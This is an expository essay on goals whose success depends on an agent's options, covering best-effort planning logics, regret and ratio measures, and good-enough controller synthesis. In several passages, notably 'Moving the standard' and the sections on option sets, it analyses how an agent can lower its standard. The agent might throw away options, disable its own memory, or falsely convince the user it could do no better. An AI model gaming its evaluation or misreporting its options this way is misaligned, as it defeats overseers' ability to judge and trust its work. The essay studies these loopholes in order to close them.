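# Judging an agent's success by what it could have achieved

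## What it means for success to depend on the options

An option-relative goal is a goal whose satisfaction depends on what an agent could have done, as well as on what it did or what happened. "Reach the summit" is an ordinary goal, because we only need to know whether the climber got to the top. "Reach the summit if it can be reached" is option-relative, because judging a climber who didn't get to the top requires knowing which routes were open that day. Goals of this form appear in automated planning, the automatic design of controllers, decision theory, learning theory, economics, and ethics, where many philosophers hold that nobody ought to do what they cannot do ("ought implies can"). A fixed target is too hard for an agent that starts badly placed and too easy for one that starts well placed, and tying the target to the agent's options corrects for both. But an agent that can influence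 its options, or other people's beliefs about them, can influence the standard it has to meet.

A bicycle courier starts the day with 10 parcels. Given the streets and the opening hours, she could deliver at most 8 by bicycle, and she delivers 6. Whether she succeeded depends on what her employer means by success. Under most of the definitions below, the 8 parcels she could have delivered matter as much as the 6 she did deliver.

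### Domains, trajectories and policies

Planning researchers describe an agent's situation with a model called a domain, which specifies the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and the states each action may lead to. *The Trembling-Hand Problem for LTLf Planning* (2024) represents the last part as a transition function, which takes a state and an action and returns the set of states that may follow. If that set always has exactly one member, the domain is deterministic. An action with several possible results is non-deterministic, and the agent cannot choose which one occurs. The courier's state consists of her position, the time and the parcels still in her bag. Ringing a doorbell is non-deterministic because the customer may be out.

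A trajectory is a complete sequence of states. Suppose for now that every customer is at home. The courier's plan can then be a list of actions, which produces exactly one trajectory from a given start. A goal can be a set of acceptable trajectories, such as those in which all parcels are gone by six and the courier never goes through the park. The plan succeeds if its trajectory is in the set.

When customers may be out, a fixed list of actions is little use to the courier, because she cannot know in advance what state she will be in when she reaches the fourth item. She needs a policy, which is a rule that specifies an action for each state. A policy has a set of possible trajectories, one for each combination of answered and unanswered doorbells. Baral and Zhao point out in *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions* that the goal "eventually reach p", where p is some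 desired condition, then becomes ambiguous, because some of a policy's trajectories may reach p while others miss it. The user has to decide whether all of them must reach p, or at least one, or whether p must remain reachable at every point along the way. Each of these requirements is a condition on the policy's whole set of trajectories.

### Why the agent's own trajectories are not enough

Computer scientists call a requirement on a set of trajectories a hyperproperty. *A Temporal Logic of Security* (2013) defines a trace property as a set of traces (trajectories, in the terms used here), which a system satisfies if all its traces are in the set. It defines a hyperproperty as a set of sets of traces, which a system satisfies if its own set of traces is one of those sets. Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues (2023), in *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour*, illustrate the difference with a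 robot that must cross a grid to a target cell, avoiding forbidden cells, in as few steps as possible. One trajectory is enough to show that the robot arrived, but showing that its route was the shortest requires comparing it with the other routes.

The other routes are all those the grid permits, including ones the robot's own policy would never produce. Baral and Zhao (2006), in *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies*, illustrate this with two small domains, each with one state where p is false and one where p is true. In both domains, the agent starts where p is false and can take an action that may either move it to the other state or leave it where it is. One domain also has a second action that always moves the agent to the state where p is true. The goal is to guarantee p if possible, and otherwise to keep p always reachable.

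Now consider the policy of always trying the unreliable action. It yields the same set of trajectories in both domains: the agent tries, perhaps many times, and may or may not get across. Where the reliable action does not exist, this policy is acceptable. Where it does exist, the very same set of trajectories counts as a failure, because the agent passed up a certainty. (Baral and Zhao build on this pair a proof that some goals need a language that can quantify over policies.)

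"The best available set of trajectories" is defined only once the initial state, the actions and the dynamics are specified. Together these determine the option set, which is the set of policies open to the agent from a given state in a given domain. If the courier started at noon instead of 8 a.m., had a van, or found a bridge closed, the best result she could have achieved might no longer be 8 deliveries, even if her log still showed the same six.

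The same dependence appears in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from numerical rewards. An ordinary reward function depends only on states and actions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, define a "modal" reward function that also depends on the transition function, so it can encode instructions such as "you should always be able to return to the start state". They prove that in any given environment, some ordinary reward ranks all policies in the same order as the modal one. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition function never affects the ranking.

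A dispatcher could try to use the first half of that theorem by listing every street and hour from which the courier can still get back to the depot before it closes, and fining her whenever she leaves the list. Skalse and Abate object that making such a list takes a lot of work and detailed knowledge of the environment. The list would also depend on her vehicle, so one made for a bicycle would be wrong once she gets the van.

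### Scoring six parcels

Let $V^{\pi}(s)$ be the result of policy $\pi$ from state $s$, and let $V^*(s)$ be the best result that any policy in the option set can achieve from $s$. An employer who measures the courier's result against $V^*(s)$ is using $V^*(s)$ as the comparator. On the bicycle, her result is 6 and the comparator is 8. With a van that could deliver everything, the comparator is 10.

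For dominance, let $W(\pi)$ be the set of ways the environment might behave under which $\pi$ reaches the target. If the target $g$ is 10 parcels and every customer is at home, the same six deliveries score as follows.

| Reading | Formula | Bicycle | Van |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | $V^{\pi}(s) \geq g$ | fails | fails |
| Conditional | $V^*(s) \geq g \Rightarrow V^{\pi}(s) \geq g$ | met, vacuously | fails |
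| Regret | $V^*(s) - V^{\pi}(s)$ | 2 | 4 |
| Ratio | $V^{\pi}(s) / V^*(s)$ | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| Dominance | no $\pi'$ with $W(\pi) \subsetneq W(\pi')$ | met, vacuously | fails |

The absolute reading ignores the options. Ten parcels is the target, six is less than ten, and the vehicle makes no difference.

On the conditional reading, an agent fails only if it could have succeeded and did not. The courier on the bicycle meets "deliver 10 if possible" because 10 was not possible. Her success is vacuous, since she satisfies the goal only because its condition is false and would also have satisfied it by delivering nothing. Baral and Zhao accept this for their own version of the goal, which an agent with no route to p achieves "even if it does nothing". There are good reasons to allow vacuous success. *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* (2025) gives the example of a coffee machine that must produce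 a coffee whenever a user presses the button. No machine can meet that specification, since users may refuse to refill the water. If the specification excuses the machine in those cases, engineers can build one that meets it.

The regret reading scores the agent by how far its result falls short of the comparator, and the ratio reading by the proportion of the comparator it achieved. The two treat scale differently. A courier who falls 2 short of 8 and a depot that falls 2 short of 800 have the same regret, but their ratios are 0.75 and 0.9975. For online learning, where an algorithm must act before it sees what comes next, *A Tale of Two Metrics* (2015) proves that no algorithm can both keep its cost within a constant factor of the optimum and keep its total regret growing more slowly than time. Comparisons of the two measures need careful reading because researchers often change the comparator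 along with the arithmetic. *Best of Both Worlds in Online Control* (2022) measures the ratio against the best unrestricted sequence of actions and regret against the best single policy from a fixed class, while *Optimal Competitive-Ratio Control* (2022) uses the same clairvoyant controller for both.

Dominance needs no numerical measure. An agent has done its best if no other policy succeeds in every case where its own does and in at least one more. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has to assemble an arch of blocks beside a human who can always take it apart. No policy guarantees the arch, so the robot can satisfy the conditional goal "build it if you can guarantee it" by sitting idle. Dominance rules out idleness, because an idle policy never produces an arch and a building policy produces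 one whenever the human cooperates. Undominated policies always exist, and where some policy guarantees success, the undominated policies are exactly the ones that guarantee it.

The later paper *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (De Giacomo, Parretti and Zhu, 2025) restates an equivalent test that applies at every point along the way. From any history, a policy is winning if it succeeds however the environment behaves, pending if it succeeds for some behaviours and not others, and losing if it succeeds for none. A policy does its best if, at every history it can reach, it has the highest of these values that any policy could have from there. A courier who needs a raised bridge to come down must therefore stay able to cross if it does, and once the bridge is down and delivery is certain to work, she must deliver.

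Dominance can leave a lot undecided. Suppose the courier can take the last parcel over the bridge or the level crossing, either may be closed, and she has time to try only one. Each route succeeds in some cases where the other fails, so neither dominates, and by this standard she has done her best whichever she picks. This is true even if the bridge is open nine days in ten and the crossing only one day in ten.

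The formulas don't specify how to turn a set of trajectories in a non-deterministic domain into the single number $V^{\pi}(s)$. Skalse and Abate use the expected total reward, with later rewards discounted. Hunter, Pérez and Raskin (2015), in *Reactive Synthesis Without Regret*, use both an antagonistic value, the best the agent can secure against a hostile environment, and a cooperative value, the best it can get if the environment helps. If three of the courier's customers may be out, she might have an antagonistic value of 5 and a cooperative value of 8. Delivering six parcels would then exceed her antagonistic value but fall short of her cooperative value.

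### Foresight and hindsight

A coin bet shows another ambiguity in "the best she could have done". The coin lands heads six times in ten. A correct call pays 10 and a wrong call pays nothing. The agent calls heads, and the coin lands tails.

Judged in foresight, the comparator is the best policy given what the agent could have known. Calling heads is worth 6 on average and calling tails 4, so the agent followed the best policy and has a regret of 0. Judged in hindsight, the comparator is the best action given how chance fell. That action was to call tails, which would have paid 10, so the regret is 10. An agent who had foolishly called tails would have a foresight regret of 2 and a hindsight regret of 0. With $\omega$ for the way chance falls and $E$ for the average over it, the two comparators are

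$$\max_{\pi} E[V(\pi,\omega)] = 6 \qquad \text{and} \qquad E[\max_{\pi} V(\pi,\omega)] = 10.$$

The hindsight value is never smaller than the foresight value. Here the gap is 4, and skill at calling coins can't close it. The conditional reading, "win if you can", also has a foresight and a hindsight version. Every loser meets the foresight version, because no call guarantees a win, but fails the hindsight version, because the other call would have won.

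The theory of optimal stopping, which studies when to accept one of a series of offers, calls the two comparators the prophet and the philosopher. The prophet sees every offer in advance. The philosopher, as *Combinatorial Philosopher Inequalities* (2025) explains, has unlimited computing power and makes the best possible decisions as the offers arrive, but cannot see future offers. The gap between their results depends on the problem. *Prophet Inequalities* (2024) describes the classical result that a gambler who may accept only one offer, and who plays optimally, can always get at least half of what the prophet gets.

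That guarantee assumes a gambler who knows the odds. *Bayesian Optimal Stopping* (2026) considers a gambler who is unsure which of $K$ possible worlds she is in, and gives a case where no rule achieves much more than $1/K$ of the prophet's value. In each world the offers rise steeply and then stop, one step later than in the world before, and she can't tell the worlds apart until the offers stop. She therefore risks either accepting early and missing far larger offers, or waiting too long and getting nothing. With a hundred such worlds, a gambler who plays as well as possible may get only about 1 per cent of the prophet's value.

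Hindsight comparators are still common, partly because they are easier to work with. *New Philosopher Inequalities for Online Bayesian Matching, via Pivotal Sampling* (2024) calls the online optimum a natural benchmark that remains understudied, largely because of its technical difficulty. The choice of comparator also determines what a shortfall measures. *Prophet Secretary Against the Online Optimal* (2023) compares algorithms with the online optimum, so that any loss reflects limits on computation rather than the need to decide before the future is known.

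The regret that Hunter and colleagues study is a hindsight notion too: the difference between what a player won and what she could have won had she known her opponent's strategy in advance. For a strategy $\sigma$, with $\tau$ ranging over the opponent's strategies and $\sigma'$ over the player's own alternatives, they define it as

$$\mathrm{reg}(\sigma) = \sup_{\tau}\Big(\sup_{\sigma'} \mathrm{Val}(\sigma',\tau) - \mathrm{Val}(\sigma,\tau)\Big),$$

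where sup stands for the largest value, or the limit if there is no largest. They mention the Canadian traveller, a driver who does not know which roads snow has closed and wants a journey not much longer than the shortest open route. The set of opponents matters here as much as the player's own options. In one small game of theirs the lowest regret a player can secure is 1 if the opponent may do anything, 1/2 if the opponent must follow a sequence of moves that takes no account of the state of play, and 0 if the opponent must respond in the same way each time a position recurs. In the last case the player can try a move once, see what happens, and lose nothing in the long run.

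### Moving the standard

A foresight comparator does not distort the agent's incentives as long as $V^*(s)$ is fixed, because the policy with the least regret or the highest ratio is then the policy with the best result. The comparator can distort incentives when the agent has some influence over it. Shrinking means removing one's own options, as when the courier lends her van to a colleague for the day. Misreporting means giving a false account of them, as when she tells the dispatcher that the van will not start. Reshaping means changing the environment that determines them, as when she persuades the depot to open so late that no vehicle could deliver more than 8.

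In each case she delivers the same 6 parcels. If her employer uses 8 as the comparator instead of 10, her regret falls from 4 to 2, her ratio rises from 0.6 to 0.75, and the goal "deliver 10 if possible" goes from failed to vacuously met. If she then persuades the council to reopen a bridge, so that she could deliver 9 by bicycle, her regret rises from 2 to 3.

An employer who fixed the comparator at dawn, while the van was still in the yard, would not be fooled by the loan, so a general test has to take the details of the goal into account. For any option-relative goal, the test is whether the agent can score better by shrinking, misreporting or reshaping its options while doing no better at the task itself.

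## A planner told to try its best

Ordinary programs seldom have option-relative goals. As Baral and Zhao remark, nobody requires a program to try its best to sort. A program that fails to sort has a bug. But a robot's actions can go wrong even when its plan is sound, so "try your best to reach p" is a natural instruction for a robot. It is hard to say exactly which policies obey that instruction.

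Pistore and Traverso, in *Planning as Model Checking for Extended Goals in Non-Deterministic Domains*, observed that a planner can enforce some requirements on every possible execution of a plan, but others only on some executions. Dal Lago, Pistore and Traverso (2002), in *Planning with a Language for Extended Goals*, then proposed a goal language with separate operators for doing and trying. A policy satisfies "DoReach p" if all its trajectories reach p. It satisfies "TryReach p" if, at every point it may lead to, at least one possible continuation reaches p. "DoMaint" and "TryMaint" are for keeping p true. "Fail" joins two goals, and the agent pursues the second once it becomes clear that the first can't be achieved.

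Baral and Zhao translated these operators into temporal logic in 2004 and found that "TryMaint p" and "DoMaint p" expressed the same requirement, that p holds in every state of every trajectory. They found this "somewhat unintuitive" and suggested a weaker sense of trying, in which the agent must always have some continuation where p stays true.

"TryReach p" has a different problem. It sets the same standard in every domain, whatever the agent's options are. If every route to p risks a dead end, no policy meets the standard, even though an agent plainly tries harder under some policies than under others.

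### Three grades of policy

*Formulating "Trying Ones Best"*, a set of slides by Baral, Lifschitz and Zhao (2005), starts by comparing four actions an agent might take to reach p. Action b leads to a state from which the agent can never reach p. Action c is better than b because it leads either to p or to such a state. Action d is better than c because it either leads to p or leaves the agent where it is, free to try again. Action a is better than d because it always leads to p.

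Actions c, d and a illustrate three grades of policy, one for each of the earlier readings of "eventually reach p". A weak policy may reach p, a strong cyclic policy keeps p reachable at every point along the way, and a strong policy guarantees p. In symbols, the three grades are

$$E_\pi\Diamond p, \qquad A_\pi\Box E_\pi\Diamond p, \qquad A_\pi\Diamond p.$$

Here $\Diamond$ means "eventually", $\Box$ means "always", $E_\pi$ means "on some trajectory of the agent's policy" and $A_\pi$ means "on all trajectories of the agent's policy". If the agent stays put once it reaches p, every strong policy is also strong cyclic, and every strong cyclic policy is also weak. A strong cyclic policy doesn't guarantee that the agent reaches p, since the agent could be unlucky for ever. "TryReach p" requires a strong cyclic policy, and "DoReach p" requires a strong one.

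The operators $E_\pi$ and $A_\pi$ were the main novelty of Baral and Zhao's 2004 paper. An established logic called CTL\* already had operators $E$ and $A$, for "on some path" and "on all paths". These are poorly suited to judging a policy because they range over every trajectory that the domain permits, whatever policy the agent follows. $E\Diamond p$ is true wherever the agent could reach p, even if its policy leads to a dead end. $A\Diamond p$ can be false even when the agent's policy guarantees p, because some action that the policy never uses leads elsewhere. Baral and Zhao therefore added $E_\pi$ and $A_\pi$ to the existing pair and called the result π-CTL\*.

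With both pairs available, π-CTL\* can already express some option-relative goals. The formula $E\Diamond p \to E_\pi\Diamond p$ means that if any trajectory in the domain reaches p, then some trajectory of the agent's policy must reach it. Baral and Zhao prove in their next paper that π-CTL\* cannot express the equivalent goal for guaranteeing p, rather than making it possible.

### A proof with two small domains

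The proof uses the two small domains described earlier. $\Phi_1$ has both a reliable and an unreliable action for reaching p, and $\Phi_2$ has only the unreliable one. The goal, to guarantee p if possible and otherwise keep it reachable, now applies at every point along the way. As before, always taking the unreliable action is acceptable only in $\Phi_2$.

Baral and Zhao first prove, as a lemma, that any π-CTL\* formula true of this policy in one domain is also true of it in the other. They argue by induction on the structure of formulas, checking the simplest formulas and then checking that no way of building a longer formula from shorter ones introduces a difference.

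The simplest formulas are bare propositions such as p, which have the same truth values in both domains. If formulas agree in both domains, combining them with "and", "or" and "not" preserves that agreement. $E_\pi$ and $A_\pi$ also preserve it, because the policy has the same trajectories in both domains.

That leaves $E$ and $A$, which range over everything the domain permits. The extra action in $\Phi_1$ makes no difference to them, because the reliable action can only move the agent across, and the unreliable action does that too whenever it works. The two domains therefore permit exactly the same trajectories. The reliable action lets the agent confine itself to the trajectory that crosses at once, but no operator in π-CTL\* refers to the trajectories of a policy that the agent could have followed but didn't.

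Now suppose that some π-CTL\* formula did express the goal. It would have to be true of the policy in $\Phi_2$ and false of it in $\Phi_1$, which the lemma rules out. (Baral and Zhao thank Vladimir Lifschitz for the proof.)

Baral and Zhao admit that their argument relies on intuition about which policies are acceptable. In *Representing and Reasoning about Goals and Policies of Agents*, Zhao (2010) replaces the intuition with a definition, in which a goal is a function that takes an initial state and a transition function and returns the acceptable sets of trajectories. The goal in the proof is a function that no π-CTL\* formula defines. For $\Phi_1$, it returns only the set whose single trajectory crosses at once. For $\Phi_2$, it returns the set of trajectories that cross after any number of attempts.

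Baral and Zhao's remedy is a new quantifier, $\mathrm{EP}$, for "there exists a policy", together with a counterpart for "for all policies". The formula $\mathrm{EP}\,\varphi$ is true in a state if some policy available there makes $\varphi$ true, with that policy replacing the agent's own inside $\varphi$. They call the extended language P-CTL\*. In it, the goal from the proof is

$$A_\pi\Box\big[(\mathrm{EP}A_\pi\Diamond p \Rightarrow A_\pi\Diamond p) \wedge (\neg\mathrm{EP}A_\pi\Diamond p \Rightarrow A_\pi\Box E_\pi\Diamond p)\big].$$

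A formula that begins with $\mathrm{EP}$ has the same truth value whatever the agent's own policy is, because $\mathrm{EP}$ swaps in another policy. "There is a policy that guarantees p" describes the agent's situation, so it cannot be a goal on its own, but it can be the condition of a conditional goal, as it is here.

It can also describe something for the agent to preserve. Baral and Zhao describe a robot that must reach a destination and, until it gets there, must always have a guaranteed way to reach a charging station. This robot fails if it acts in a way that loses that guarantee, though a robot with a conditional goal may be excused for doing the same.

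Logics for games already had a similar quantifier, as Baral and Zhao acknowledge. They doubt that the two approaches match exactly, because a single transition in those games is deterministic.

They conclude that whether a policy satisfies a goal depends on the domain. As in 2004, they also accept vacuous success, so an agent that gives up and correctly reports that p is unreachable has "tried its best".

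### Five states and five policies

The goal in the proof has only two levels. No policy satisfies it if the agent can neither guarantee p nor keep p always reachable. The agent starts in this position in Baral and Zhao's larger example.

There are five states, and p is true only in $s_4$. The agent starts in $s_1$, where action $a_1$ may lead to $s_2$, $s_3$ or $s_5$, while $a_6$ always leads to $s_5$, a dead end. From $s_2$, action $a_2$ always leads to $s_4$, while $a_5$ either leads to $s_4$ or leaves the agent in $s_2$. From $s_3$, action $a_3$ either leads to $s_4$ or leaves the agent in $s_3$, while $a_4$ leads to $s_4$ or $s_5$. The agent can also stay where it is in any state.

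The best available grade of policy therefore depends on the state. It is strong in $s_2$ and strong cyclic in $s_3$. In $s_1$ it is only weak, because $a_1$ may lead directly to the dead end. In $s_5$ the agent has no policy of any grade.

Baral and Zhao write one conditional goal for each grade:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{weak:}\quad & A_\pi\Box(\mathrm{EP}E_\pi\Diamond p \Rightarrow E_\pi\Diamond p)\\
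\text{strong cyclic:}\quad & A_\pi\Box(\mathrm{EP}A_\pi\Box E_\pi\Diamond p \Rightarrow A_\pi\Box E_\pi\Diamond p)\\
\text{strong:}\quad & A_\pi\Box(\mathrm{EP}A_\pi\Diamond p \Rightarrow A_\pi\Diamond p)
\end{aligned}$$

Each requires that, in every state the agent's policy may lead to, if some policy has the given grade from there, the agent's policy has it too. The results for five policies follow.

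| Policy | In $s_1$ | In $s_2$ | In $s_3$ | Weak conditional | Strong cyclic conditional | Strong conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_3$ | met | met | met |
| 2 | $a_1$ | $a_2$ | $a_4$ | met | fails | met |
| 3 | $a_1$ | $a_5$ | $a_3$ | met | met | fails |
| 4 | $a_1$ | $a_5$ | $a_4$ | met | fails | fails |
| 5 | $a_6$ | – | – | fails | met, vacuously | met, vacuously |

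Policy 5 leads straight to the dead end, yet it satisfies "if you can guarantee p, guarantee it". The policy only reaches $s_1$ and $s_5$, and nothing guarantees p from either state, so the condition is always false.

Policy 3 fails the same conditional because in $s_2$ it uses $a_5$ when $a_2$ would have guaranteed p. Yet if repeated attempts eventually work, an agent following policy 3 reaches p unless $a_1$ takes it directly to the dead end. Policy 5 never reaches p, but it satisfies the conditional because it keeps the agent out of $s_2$, where the agent could have guaranteed p. Taken alone, the strong conditional therefore accepts policy 5 and rejects policy 3, even though policy 3 often reaches p.

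The strong cyclic conditional also accepts policy 5. The same problem appears in the 2005 slides, in an earlier version of the example with seven policies and slightly different actions. Baral and colleagues label the dead-end policy "Really bad!", but their table shows it passing both the strong and the strong cyclic conditionals.

The weak conditional eliminates policy 5. Some policies may reach p from $s_1$, so this time the condition is true, but policy 5 has no trajectory that reaches p. Baral and Zhao therefore define "trying ones best to reach p" as the conjunction of all three conditionals. The strong cyclic conditional eliminates policies 2 and 4, and the strong one eliminates policies 3 and 4, so only policy 1 is left.

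Since each grade includes the ones above it, the conjunction requires the agent's policy to have, in every state it may lead to, the highest grade available from that state. Without the middle grade, this would closely resemble the test for best-effort strategies, which sorts policies into winning, pending and losing. How much the middle grade adds depends on the domain. In the slides' version of the example, only policy 1 satisfies both the weak and strong conditionals, but in the 2006 version policy 2 also satisfies them, even though it takes a needless risk in $s_3$.

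Baral and Zhao intend the standard to change as the agent acts. An agent that can't guarantee p at first may be lucky enough to reach a state where it can, and from then on it must. But the standard also falls when the agent ends up in a worse position, whether through bad luck or its own choices. The only protection against the agent lowering its own standard is the check in the state it is leaving. This check is enough to stop an agent that can guarantee p from settling for a possibility of p, because its policy would then no longer have the highest grade available in that state.

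### Shrinking within a grade

The check can miss a loss that leaves the grade unchanged. The following example is new, not taken from Baral and Zhao.

The courier has one parcel left. She can give it to a stranger going the right way, who will either deliver it or vanish with it (action a), or she can ride to the bridge (action b). If the bridge is open, she is certain to deliver the parcel. If it is closed, she can still try for the last ferry, which will take her across unless it has already left.

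At the start she has no strong policy, because either plan may fail, and no strong cyclic policy, because either plan may leave her with nothing more to try. Both plans are weak, which is the best grade available. After action a, either the parcel has arrived or she has no options left, so the conjunction requires nothing further. After action b, she must cross if the bridge is open and try for the ferry if it is closed, and both plans pass if she does so.

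If the two possible results of every uncertain step were equally likely, action a would succeed 50% of the time and action b 75% of the time. A defender of the conjunction can reply that the domain doesn't specify any probabilities. The stranger may be honest 99% of the time, in which case action a could well be the better choice, so a standard that ignores probabilities is right to allow both actions. I think this reply is fair in the stranger's case.

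It helps much less with a small variation. Suppose the courier throws away her ferry money and then rides to the bridge. If the bridge is open, she delivers as before. If it is closed, she can do nothing more. Whatever the odds that the bridge is open, this is no better than keeping the money, since throwing it away does not open the bridge. But the policy still passes all three conditionals. The best grade available at the start is "weak", and her policy earns it because the bridge may be open. Once she is at a closed bridge with no money, the "if" part of every conditional is false, so nothing more is required of her. If she had kept the money, she would have had to try for the ferry.

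(The dominance reading catches her only if the model specifies that the bridge is open or closed regardless of what she does with her money. In a bare planning domain, riding to the bridge with money and riding there without it are separate uncertain transitions, and nothing makes their results agree.)

How much an agent can throw away like this depends on the grade. If a strong policy is available, every policy that passes is strong, and the agent reaches p whichever one it follows. If the best available grade is strong cyclic, the agent may waste time, but it still reaches p if repeated attempts eventually work. If the best available grade is weak, there is no such limit. A policy that succeeds 999 times in 1,000 and one that succeeds once in 1,000 are both weak, so an agent that could follow the first may choose the second and still pass.

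Fixing the standard at the start of the day would not help, because the best grade at the start was already weak. A finer scale would help, such as one based on the probability of reaching p. Zhao notes that these languages have a related limitation, since a policy either satisfies a formula or does not, and there is no way to express that one policy comes closer than another. Zhao leaves the problem open.

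### Preferences between goals

Zhao's thesis also offers a shorter way to write "try your best", using an operator for preference, written here as $\rhd$. To satisfy $f \rhd g$, a policy must satisfy both $f$ and $g$ if any policy can. If no policy can satisfy both, it must satisfy $f$ if any policy can, and failing that $g$. If no policy satisfies either, then every policy satisfies $f \rhd g$. Trying one's best to reach p becomes

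$$A_\pi\Box\big((\text{strong} \rhd \text{strong cyclic}) \rhd \text{weak}\big).$$

Zhao gives the example of a doctor who is choosing between plans for an operation and must pick the best actions at every stage because the outcomes are uncertain.

Zhao points out that the last clause of the definition allows vacuous success again, and suggests that a user who wants at least one of the two goals met should add "$f$ or $g$" as a further requirement. This works well for a single choice between two goals, but for "try your best" it matters a great deal where the user adds the requirement.

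Suppose the user requires the agent's policy to have at least one of the three grades in every state it may lead to. Since weak is the lowest grade, p must then remain reachable throughout, which is the definition of a strong cyclic policy. This goal is at least as demanding as "TryReach p", and no policy could meet it from $s_1$ in the five-state example. If the user instead adds the requirement only at the start, an agent that begins in a hopeless position no longer counts as successful, but the courier who throws away her ferry money still does. The vacuous clause is hard to remove because it excuses unlucky agents as well as careless ones.

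### Which options count

So far the option set has contained every policy that assigns one action to each state. Zhao shows that this restriction matters. In one of the thesis's examples, an agent must first reach a state where p is true and then one where q is true. Its only route goes from the start to p, back to the start, and on to q, so it must take one action on its first visit to the start and a different one on its return. No policy in the option set can do that, but a policy that depends on the history so far can.

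Zhao therefore lets a goal depend on the kind of policy the agent can follow (its policy structure), as well as on the initial state and the domain. "Try your best" then requires more of an agent that can remember where it has been. This also gives the agent another way to shrink its options, since an agent able to disable its own memory could lower the standard it has to meet.

Zhao's account of two agents with different policy structures also involves the user's beliefs. Both agents start in the same state and are told to try their best to reach p. One is capable of reaching p and must do so. The other need not act at all, as long as it "can convince the user" that it is unable to reach p. This is looser than the formal definitions, because $\mathrm{EP}$ refers to the policies that exist, and a false excuse does not change those.

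But a user may find it hard to check the excuse. Zhao proves that deciding whether any policy satisfies a given goal is EXPTIME-hard, even in π-CTL\*, when the domain is described compactly by the conditions and effects of its actions. Roughly, this means the time needed can grow exponentially with the length of the description. Zhao gives fast algorithms for finding weak, strong cyclic and strong policies, but they work on an explicit list of states, and a domain with 40 independent yes-or-no facts has about a trillion states. A user who can't search that many has to rely on the agent's own account of what it could have done.

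## Controllers that must succeed whenever success was possible

An engineer who builds an agent can decide in advance which failures to excuse. In reactive synthesis, an algorithm takes a specification and either constructs a controller that meets it or reports that no such controller exists. At each step, the controller reads inputs set by the environment and chooses its outputs based on all the inputs so far. The specification is usually a formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), which describes a single infinite sequence of events using operators such as "always" and "eventually". Traditionally, the controller must satisfy the formula on every possible sequence of inputs.

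This is often too strict. Almagor and Kupferman (2020), in *Good-Enough Synthesis*, give the example of a system that receives requests and issues grants. The specification requires infinitely many steps with both a request and a grant, and infinitely many with neither:

$$\psi = \Box\Diamond(\mathit{req} \wedge \mathit{grant}) \wedge \Box\Diamond(\neg\mathit{req} \wedge \neg\mathit{grant}).$$

If nobody ever makes a request, no controller can satisfy $\psi$. A traditional algorithm therefore returns no controller, although a sensible one could simply issue a grant exactly when there is a request.

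Engineers usually deal with this by adding an assumption about the environment, for example that requests will keep coming. This creates another problem if the controller can make the assumption false. Good-enough synthesis needs no such assumption. It requires the controller to succeed on every input sequence except those for which no outputs would have worked.

### Hopeful inputs

Almagor and Kupferman call an input sequence $x$ hopeful if some output sequence $y$ would satisfy the specification when combined with it. A controller $f$ is good enough if it satisfies the specification on every hopeful input sequence. Writing $x \otimes y$ for the course of events that combines $x$ and $y$, the requirement is

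$$\text{for every } x:\quad (\exists y.\; x \otimes y \models \psi) \;\Rightarrow\; x \otimes f(x) \models \psi.$$

This is the conditional reading, applied to each input sequence separately. In the example, an input sequence is hopeful if it has infinitely many steps with a request and infinitely many without. The controller that grants exactly when there is a request satisfies $\psi$ on every hopeful sequence, so it is good enough.

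The problem reduces to ordinary synthesis for the formula $(\exists O.\psi) \rightarrow \psi$, where $O$ stands for the outputs. The formula says that if some output would satisfy the specification, the controller's output does. Translating it directly into an automaton would add an exponential to the complexity. Almagor and Kupferman avoid this by building an automaton for the failures, in which the controller's outputs violate $\psi$ but other outputs would have satisfied it. Checking whether other outputs would have worked takes little computation, because they can take an automaton for $\psi$, erase the outputs from its transitions and let it guess them. They then solve ordinary synthesis for the complement of the failure automaton.

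They conclude that good-enough synthesis is no harder than ordinary synthesis. Both are 2EXPTIME-complete, which roughly means that the time needed can grow as an exponential of an exponential of the formula's length. If the time were $2^{2^n}$ steps, a formula of length 5 would take about 4 billion steps and one of length 6 about 18 billion billion. Good-enough synthesis can't be easier in general either, because the two problems are the same when every input sequence is hopeful, as is the case in the hardest known instances of ordinary synthesis.

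Much of this computation goes into translating the formula. *The 2-Token Theorem* (2025) and *History-Deterministic Parity Automata* consider specifications that an engineer supplies directly as a deterministic parity automaton. This machine reads events one at a time and accepts or rejects according to the numbers, called priorities, on the states it keeps revisiting. If we erase the outputs from the events, the machine reads only inputs and has to guess the outputs. A good-enough controller exists exactly when some rule can make those guesses from the inputs so far and still succeed on every hopeful sequence. Both papers show that checking for such a rule takes polynomial time if the number of priorities is fixed, and polynomial space otherwise.

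A user who sees a good-enough controller fail can't tell whether success was possible. Almagor and Kupferman suggest splitting the specification into a strong part, which the controller must satisfy on every input sequence, and a weak part, which it must satisfy on the hopeful ones. They also add monitors that raise a green flag once success is certain and a red flag once the inputs have ruled it out. If the inputs so far would have let some controller reach a position from which it could guarantee success, a good-enough controller has reached such a position too.

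### A comparator that knows the future

Whether an input sequence is hopeful depends on the whole sequence, including inputs that arrive after the controller has acted. Suppose the coin bet is repeated forever, and each output $q$ must match the next input $p$. The specification is $\Box(\bigcirc p \leftrightarrow q)$, where $\bigcirc$ means "at the next step". Every input sequence is hopeful, because in hindsight the controller could have succeeded by outputting each input one step early. But no controller can know the next input, so none is good enough.

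Some specifications don't require prediction, even though they seem to. In another of Almagor and Kupferman's examples, the controller must infinitely often output "true" just before a true input, and infinitely often output "false" just before a false one. An input sequence is hopeful only if it switches between true and false infinitely often. A controller that always outputs the opposite of the current input matches the next input at every switch, so it is good enough.

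Where prediction does matter, a yes-or-no standard may be too strict, and an engineer can instead measure how far the controller falls short. Almagor and Kupferman use a version of LTL in which a course of events satisfies a formula to a degree between 0 and 1. Their example is a lift whose score depends on its slowest response to a call. No controller can answer every call immediately, so let $A$ be the best score that a controller given all the calls in advance could achieve for a particular sequence of calls. The actual controller's score, $G$, is never higher than $A$.

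The simplest requirement is that $G \geq v$ whenever $A \geq v$, for a fixed threshold $v$. Lowering the threshold can make this harder to meet, because more input sequences become hopeful. If only six rooms are open, an idle cleaning robot satisfies "clean seven if possible" but not "clean six if possible".

### Scoring a cleaning robot

Almagor and Kupferman offer three functions that combine the achievable value with the achieved value:

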